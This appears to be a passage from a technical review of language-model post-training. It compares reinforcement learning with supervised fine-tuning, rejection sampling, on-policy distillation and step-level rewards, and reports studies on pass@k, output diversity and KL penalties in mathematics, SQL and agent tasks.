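Rejection-sampling fine-tuning is the simplest supervised way to use the same data. The model generates several outputs, a verifier checks them, and SFT trains the model on those that pass. In the earlier example with four train plans, this method would train on the plan that works and discard the other three, whereas GRPO would also make those three less likely. Basic policy gradient with a pass-or-fail reward does the same calculation as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, but draws new samples after every update.

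The number of outputs kept per request affects what the model learns. Suppose the model succeeds 90% of the time on one request and 10% on another. If a developer samples eight plans for each and keeps every success, the easy request supplies about nine times as many examples. Hou and colleagues instead kept one success from up to 128 attempts, which would give both requests equal weight. Even a request with a 1% success rate would have a 72% chance of supplying an example. But including hard problems doesn't always help. Transfer improved when Hou and colleagues left out problems that the model had never solved during RL, although this reduced the dataset to about 10,000 solutions.

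### A teacher that scores every token

In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an output and a teacher, usually a stronger model, scores each token. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) gives the reward as

```
reward(token) = log p_teacher(token) − log p_student(token)
```

where both probabilities depend on the text that the student has written so far. Suppose the student swaps the two cities in the train plan. Treating each piece of text as one token, the rewards might be:

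| Text | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `"from":` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| `"Turin"` | 0.60 | 0.02 | −3.40 |
| `"to":` | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| `"Lyon"` | 0.95 | 0.90 | −0.05 |

Nearly all of the penalty falls on the first wrong city. Once the plan starts in Turin, the teacher also assigns a high probability to ending in Lyon, so the second city adds almost no penalty. GRPO would give every token in this plan the same negative advantage.

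On-policy distillation keeps SFT's detailed feedback but trains the student on its own text, as RL and DAgger do. *Extremely Sparse Supervision Incentivizes Reasoning Ability* (2026) describes SFT on a teacher's outputs as the off-policy version of this method, in which the teacher writes the text and the student learns only from the tokens the teacher chose.

The teacher still limits the student, because the reward, averaged over the tokens the student might write, can't rise above zero and reaches zero only when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's. The method also needs access to the teacher's probabilities, and the two models need compatible vocabularies. Most implementations compare the models' probabilities only for the token that the student chose. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), comparing them for all possible tokens gives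 more information but takes memory in proportion to the size of the vocabulary. The raw rewards can also make training updates explode, according to *Stabilizing On-Policy Distillation for MLLM Reasoning with Global Normalization* (2026).

Distillation often involves RL too, because the teacher may have been trained with it. *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), which compares the two kinds of distillation, trained its teachers with SFT and then, where applicable, GRPO. Dong's self-distillation on charts did not need a separate teacher.

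### Rewards for each expert step

Deng, Hsu and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reinforcement Learning*, use expert demonstrations to score the model's actions but leave it free to reason in its own way. The method, SRL, works as follows:

1. Split an expert's solution into steps.
2. Give the model the problem and the expert's steps up to some point.
3. Let the model reason, then write the next step.
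4. Score only that step, by its similarity to the expert's, and update the model with GRPO.

The score is 2M / T, where M is the number of matching elements and T is the total number of elements in both steps. An output in the wrong format gets −1. The model can learn from these scores even when it can't solve any of the problems.

Deng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 1,000 hard mathematics problems with solutions by DeepSeek-R1. The scores average several competition tests:

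| Training | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 24.6 |
| SFT on R1's reasoning | 16.6 |
| RL with a reward for the final answer | 24.5 |
| SFT on R1's final solutions, then RL | 17.4 |
| RL that starts partway through R1's solutions | 26.6 |
| SRL | 27.6 |
| SRL, then RL | 28.3 |

SFT lowered scores considerably, and RL afterwards recovered little of the loss. SRL made much better use of the same demonstrations, but its lead over RL is less certain than it appears in the table. Some of the scores come from one attempt at each problem in small tests, where one more correct answer can add 3.3 points. On the three competitions where the researchers also averaged 32 attempts per problem, the mean was 23.9 for SRL and 23.5 for RL.

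Filtering was also important. The researchers discarded problems on which all rollouts earned nearly the same reward. Without this step, SRL scored 24.7, no better than the untrained model. The RL baseline used a similar filter.

The software experiment is closer to structured outputs, because each step ends in a command that a computer can run. Deng and colleagues made 134,000 single-step examples from 5,000 successful bug-fixing sessions by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Given the right files to edit, their 7B model fixed 14.8% of the bugs in a standard benchmark, compared with 5.8% before training and 8.4% for SWE-Gym-7B, an SFT model with the same starting point. But SWE-Gym-7B dates from 2024, so it can't have been trained on these sessions, which came from a 2025 model. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of the training method from the effect of the data.

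For tool plans, SRL would mark down a working call to a different tool from the reference, as reference-matching rewards usually do. The model also gets no practice at continuing from its own errors, because every example starts from the expert's earlier steps.

### When checking is simpler than generating

If RL and SFT can learn from the same information, there is no obvious reason for RL ever to do better. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) studied this puzzle in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* for models that learn from people's preferences between pairs of texts. A developer can train the model directly on the preferences, or train a reward model on them and use it to score the model's new outputs. The second route can't add information about what people prefer, because the reward model is trained only on the original data. Swamy and colleagues prove that, under ideal conditions,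 both routes lead to the same model if the reward model and the text-writing model can represent equivalent sets of functions.

The longer route worked better in practice. They trained models to summarize posts, using the same preferences, starting checkpoint and optimizer (DPO) for both routes. For the longer route, they sampled 25 summaries per post and trained on the ones the reward model ranked best and worst. A GPT-4o judge preferred the summaries from the model trained this way. More training steps on the original preferences didn't explain the difference, and using nearly three times as many posts for the new samples hardly increased it.

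Swamy and colleagues' explanation is that checking a summary is simpler than writing one. A simple checker takes less data to learn, and RL then has to consider only models that would do well under a simple checker, while direct training has to search among all possible models. As evidence, they found that a reward model much smaller than the model writing the summaries picked the best of several summaries about as well as one as large as that model.

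The explanation predicts that RL's advantage should disappear when checking is no simpler than writing, and they tested this in two ways:

- They shortened the summaries to two words, which makes writing easier. The advantage shrank to about one percentage point.
- They scored summaries by their overlap with a reference summary, which makes checking harder, because the checker has to know the reference for every post. The advantage disappeared.

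Planning has a large gap of this kind because checking a plan with VAL is much easier than finding one. For JSON extraction with a reference-matching reward, the checker needs all the correct values, which could be written out directly as the answer. This fits Feng and colleagues' finding that SFT beat RL on the same extraction examples. *ToolRL* fits less well because RL with a reference-matching reward produced large gains there, although its SFT baselines were weak.

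The analogy isn't exact, because a plan validator doesn't learn its rules from the demonstrations. It can accept a working plan that the demonstrations don't include, which gives the model new information, so RL with a validator could have a larger advantage than Swamy and colleagues' argument implies. They also expect the advantage to disappear with unlimited data, because the demonstrations would then determine what to write in every situation. Emami and colleagues' models were probably near that point on small Blocksworld problems.

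## Does reinforcement learning find new outputs or favour ones the model already had?

Hou and colleagues matched RL's results with SFT by training on the outputs of a model that had already been through RL. RL may have discovered those outputs, or the model may already have been able to write them, but rarely did. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics, and it suggests that short RL runs mainly make rare correct outputs common. The exceptions come from runs that began with partial credit or easier tasks, and from tasks that take many steps.

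### The pass@k test

Researchers usually try to separate the two explanations with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled outputs is correct. Suppose one model solves each problem 10% of the time, while another always solves half of them and never solves the rest.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@7 | pass@50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% on every problem | 10% | 52% | 99.5% |
| Half of the problems, always | 50% | 50% | 50% |

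A developer who needs one output per request would choose the second model. But if RL had turned the first model into the second, it would have raised accuracy fivefold while removing the model's ability to solve half of the problems.

To estimate pass@k, researchers draw n samples, count the c correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of them include a correct one:

```
pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)
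```

C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 3 correct outputs among 256, pass@16 is 17.7%.

A score of zero doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem. A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 53% chance of failing 64 times in a row.

### Base models catch up in mathematics and code

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after RL on mathematics, code and questions about pictures, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The RL-trained models solved more problems with only a few samples each, but the base models typically overtook them after tens or hundreds of samples. On AIME 2024, a 7B base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After RL it solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved.

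An AIME answer is a whole number below 1,000, so some of these successes could be lucky guesses. Yue and colleagues therefore read the base model's solutions to the hardest GSM8K problems it had solved, and found sound reasoning for 24 of 25. The pattern was the same for code, where luck is a less likely explanation because a program rarely passes a full set of tests by accident.

They also followed a GRPO run on Qwen2.5-7B, using 2,000 competition problems for training and 821 for testing:

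| GRPO steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 training steps more than doubled accuracy on new problems while lowering pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps added 16 points of accuracy on the training problems but only 3 on new ones, and pass@256 on new problems fell by more than 4 points. Most of the drop in pass@256 therefore came after accuracy on new problems had made most of its gains. The drop may also depend on the algorithm, since three of the six that Yue and colleagues compared ended slightly above the base model's pass@256 on new problems.

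Other studies also suggest that RL favours outputs the model already had. Wu and colleagues found that more questions lost a verified solution after RL than gained one. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked at 29 school mathematics problems that a 1.5B model got wrong before RL and right afterwards. The model without RL solved all 29 within 64 samples.

These results show that RL can make some solutions too rare to appear in a few hundred samples, but not that the model has lost the underlying knowledge. Zhou and Li's Countdown model, for example, almost never began some solutions after RL but could still finish them. Yue and colleagues studied tasks that the model answers in a single response, and suggest that RL with many rounds of interaction might produce new outputs.

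### Counting different solutions

A model can solve the same problems as before but in fewer ways, which pass@k doesn't measure. In *RL Squeezes, SFT Expands*, Matsutani, Takashiro and colleagues (2026) sampled 256 outputs per problem and grouped those with similar wording, based on shared short character sequences. They compared four versions of public models at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters: a Qwen2.5 base model, one trained with RL, one trained with SFT on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning, and one trained with that SFT and then RL.

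Each cell below gives the average number of groups among correct outputs, then among wrong ones. HumanEval is a set of Python programming tasks, and the other three are mathematics competitions.

| Training | AIME 2024, 1.5B model | AIME 2025, 1.5B model | AMC 2023, 1.5B model | HumanEval, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.4 / 88.2 | 4.4 / 97.1 | 15.1 / 52.3 | 23.6 / 54.4 |
| RL | 3.3 / 46.1 | 2.3 / 41.1 | 8.0 / 21.0 | 5.8 / 4.6 |
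| SFT | 22.2 / 82.2 | 14.4 / 67.2 | 26.4 / 36.1 | 48.9 / 8.4 |
| SFT, then RL | 22.5 / 22.6 | 7.0 / 16.5 | 16.8 / 7.6 | 26.6 / 3.5 |

RL reduced the variety of wrong outputs in every case, partly because it left fewer wrong outputs to group. The drop in correct groups among the base models is more revealing, because these models wrote more correct outputs after RL. SFT increased the number of correct groups, though probably in part because there were more correct outputs to group. Longer reasoning also gives the wording more room to vary.

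Matsutani and colleagues also sorted the sentences in these outputs into 2,000 types and ranked the types by how often each model used them. Usage fell roughly exponentially down the ranking. RL made it fall about 2.5 times as fast, so the model relied on fewer types, while SFT slowed the decline to about a third of its original rate.

One study concludes that SFT adds correct paths and RL then removes wrong ones, which would explain why developers use the two in that order. But different teams trained the study's models on different data, and the SFT teacher had itself been trained with RL. The study therefore compares learning from a model's own attempts with copying a stronger model, and some of the difference may come from the teacher.

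### Lost alternatives in SQL

For database queries, the loss appears within a number of samples that a developer might actually use. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Choice of Divergence*, trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on BIRD and tested it on BIRD and Spider:

| Training | BIRD, one query | BIRD, pass@16 | Spider, one query | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.4% | 75.0% | 71.0% | 93.2% |
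| GRPO without a KL penalty | 58.5% | 67.7% | 73.0% | 80.6% |
| RL with the usual KL penalty | 60.0% | 71.8% | 71.0% | 80.6% |
| RL with a reversed penalty | 60.4% | 71.6% | 77.4% | 85.7% |

GRPO raised single-query accuracy on BIRD by 16 points, but its pass@16, the share of questions with at least one correct query in sixteen attempts, ended 7 points below the untrained model's. On Spider, single-query accuracy rose by 2 points while pass@16 fell by almost 13.

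The remedy in the last row averages the penalty over the original model's outputs, so the penalty keeps growing as one of those outputs disappears. The usual penalty averages over the trained model's own outputs, so an output that the model has stopped writing hardly affects it. Suppose the original model writes two correct queries equally often. If RL reduces the second query's share to 1%, the usual penalty is 0.64 and the remedy's penalty is 1.61. If RL reduces it to 0.01%, the usual penalty is still only 0.69, but the remedy's is 3.91.

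Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question before training. If at least six were correct, they took the question out of the RL set and instead trained the model to keep a stored correct answer likely. Apart from a constant, this is the SFT loss on the original model's own correct answers, so the remedy amounts to mixing some SFT into RL.

It recovered only part of the lost variety. A related version, applied to every question, raised pass@16 on BIRD to 76.6%, above the untrained model's score, but lowered single-query accuracy to 57.4%. In mathematics, a related version raised the average pass@k of Qwen2.5-Math-7B to 70.7%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO.

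The usual penalty has had mixed results. It helped on BIRD, but when Yue and colleagues added one to GRPO in mathematics, pass@128 fell much further than without it. *ReToolSQL* used a penalty that shrank to zero during training. With a small Gemma model, this slowed the loss of randomness in its outputs and raised accuracy by 2.1 points over training without a penalty.

*ReToolSQL* also measured what each stage adds for the 31B model on BIRD:

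| Training | One query | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| SFT | 72.7% | 81.3% |
| RL | 73.7% | 77.2% |
| SFT, then RL | 74.3% | 81.9% |

RL alone improved single-query accuracy but barely changed the share of questions the model could solve in 16 attempts. SFT raised that share by 4.4 points, and RL afterwards preserved the gain. When the model had failed a training question 16 times, the researchers showed it the reference query and asked it to reason towards that query. They kept the reasoning if the final query worked, so the new solutions came from the references rather than a stronger model. Since many BIRD references are wrong, some of the gain may come from learning the annotators' habits.

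### Programs that the starting model never wrote

In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the clearest case of RL finding new outputs. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 to write programs in a new language, based on a game about sorting robots. Each robot carries a strip of coloured tape, and the program must accept only robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as green, green, red, blue, blue. The prompt explains the language, which the model can't have seen before. Before RL, the model failed all 128 attempts at each of 100 test problems.

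With a pass-or-fail reward, GRPO learned nothing because every rollout failed. Sun and colleagues then trained in two stages:

1. They rewarded the share of test cases that each program passed. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with almost no fully correct programs.
2. They switched to the pass-or-fail reward. Success stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then suddenly climbed to almost 100%.

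The final model solved the whole test set. The starting model might have written a correct program once in 10,000 attempts, since at that rate there would be a 28% chance of 12,800 attempts all failing. But no developer would sample that many programs for one request, so the ability was new in practice. Those 450 steps alone took about 345,000 attempts, at 768 rollouts per step.

Training on easier problems first could replace the partial credit, but only if those problems taught the right skill. Practice on recognising patterns in the tape led to success on the target problems, while practice on about equally hard problems that involved reading the tape as a binary number didn't. On another family of problems, partial credit never led to a full solution.

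### Longer training

According to *BroRL* (2025), an earlier study, *ProRL*, claimed that long RL runs extend what a model can solve. In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) tested two of the *ProRL* models on mathematics problems that their starting model had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. Given the same number of attempts, one model solved 9 of the 115 problems and the other solved 11. Another model, Skywork-OR1, whose training encouraged more exploration, solved 21 of 99.

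Some of these successes could be chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 36% chance of failing all 1,024 attempts, so the starting models might also solve a few of these problems if given another 1,024. Chance is less likely to explain Skywork-OR1's 21.

Models trained on a stronger model's reasoning did much better: Qwen3-4B solved 66 of 112 problems and Qwen3-8B solved 77 of 116. Mayilvahanan and colleagues caution that the training setups differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, the gap suggests that small models can learn to solve many of these problems, but that RL's exploration often fails to find the solutions.

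*BroRL* proposes using more rollouts per problem instead of only training for longer. Results from Yue and colleagues give this some support, since raising the number of rollouts from 8 to 32 improved pass@128, although the base model still did better.

### Unlikely plans made of ordinary steps

The distinction between new and existing outputs is less clear on long tasks. If a plan has 20 steps and the base model has a 50% chance of getting each one right, no single step is unusual, but the whole correct plan appears about once in a million samples. Raising each probability to 95% makes the plan appear 36% of the time. RL could produce plans that the base model would almost never write, without teaching it any new step.

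In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested models on tool calls, SQL, programming and FrozenLake, a puzzle about crossing a grid safely. The RL-trained models stayed ahead of the base models as the number of samples grew, unlike in most of the mathematics studies. On tasks in a computer terminal, the base model gave the RL model's individual actions probabilities fairly close to those it gave its own actions, but complete successful runs were far more likely under the RL model.

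Much of the gain came from recovering after mistakes. In matched FrozenLake positions, the RL model chose the better move only 43% of the time, but 66% of the time after the researchers inserted a wrong move. With eight samples, a tight limit on turns shrank the model's lead and on some tasks reversed it. Varying the limit during training made the model more reliable across limits.

In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) compared RL with SFT on the same 200 training questions. Their hardest questions need two searches in sequence, such as finding a film's director and then the director's nationality. With 64 samples for each of 100 test questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 77 before training, 73 after SFT and 81 after RL.

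The gain over the untrained model is weak evidence of new abilities. The RL model gained five questions that the untrained model had missed and lost one that it had solved, but on mathematics problems, which weren't part of the training, it gained three and lost three. The difference between RL and SFT is more convincing, because RL solved nine questions that SFT missed and missed only one that SFT solved. Zhai and colleagues attribute this difference to exploration, but the SFT model learned from search sequences that they had constructed from annotations, and better demonstrations might have narrowed the gap.

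### One output or many attempts

If an application uses the first output, the developer wants probability concentrated on correct outputs. Li and colleagues' GRPO model had lost alternatives, but it was much more useful than the untrained model for answering a BIRD question with a single query.

Variety matters more when a program can pick out a correct output. A plan validator such as VAL can check 16 plans and return one that works, so the system's success rate is pass@16, which RL could lower. This is rarely possible for SQL, because nobody knows the right result in advance. When *ReToolSQL*'s RL model wrote 16 queries per question, at least one was right for 77.2% of questions, but the most common result was right for only 74.1%.

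Sampling many outputs before training also shows whether the model produces any passing outputs for pass-or-fail RL to reward. If thousands of attempts produce no valid plan, the developer first needs demonstrations, easier tasks or partial credit. A search program can also find valid plans for the model to copy, as the classical planner did for Belcamino and colleagues.
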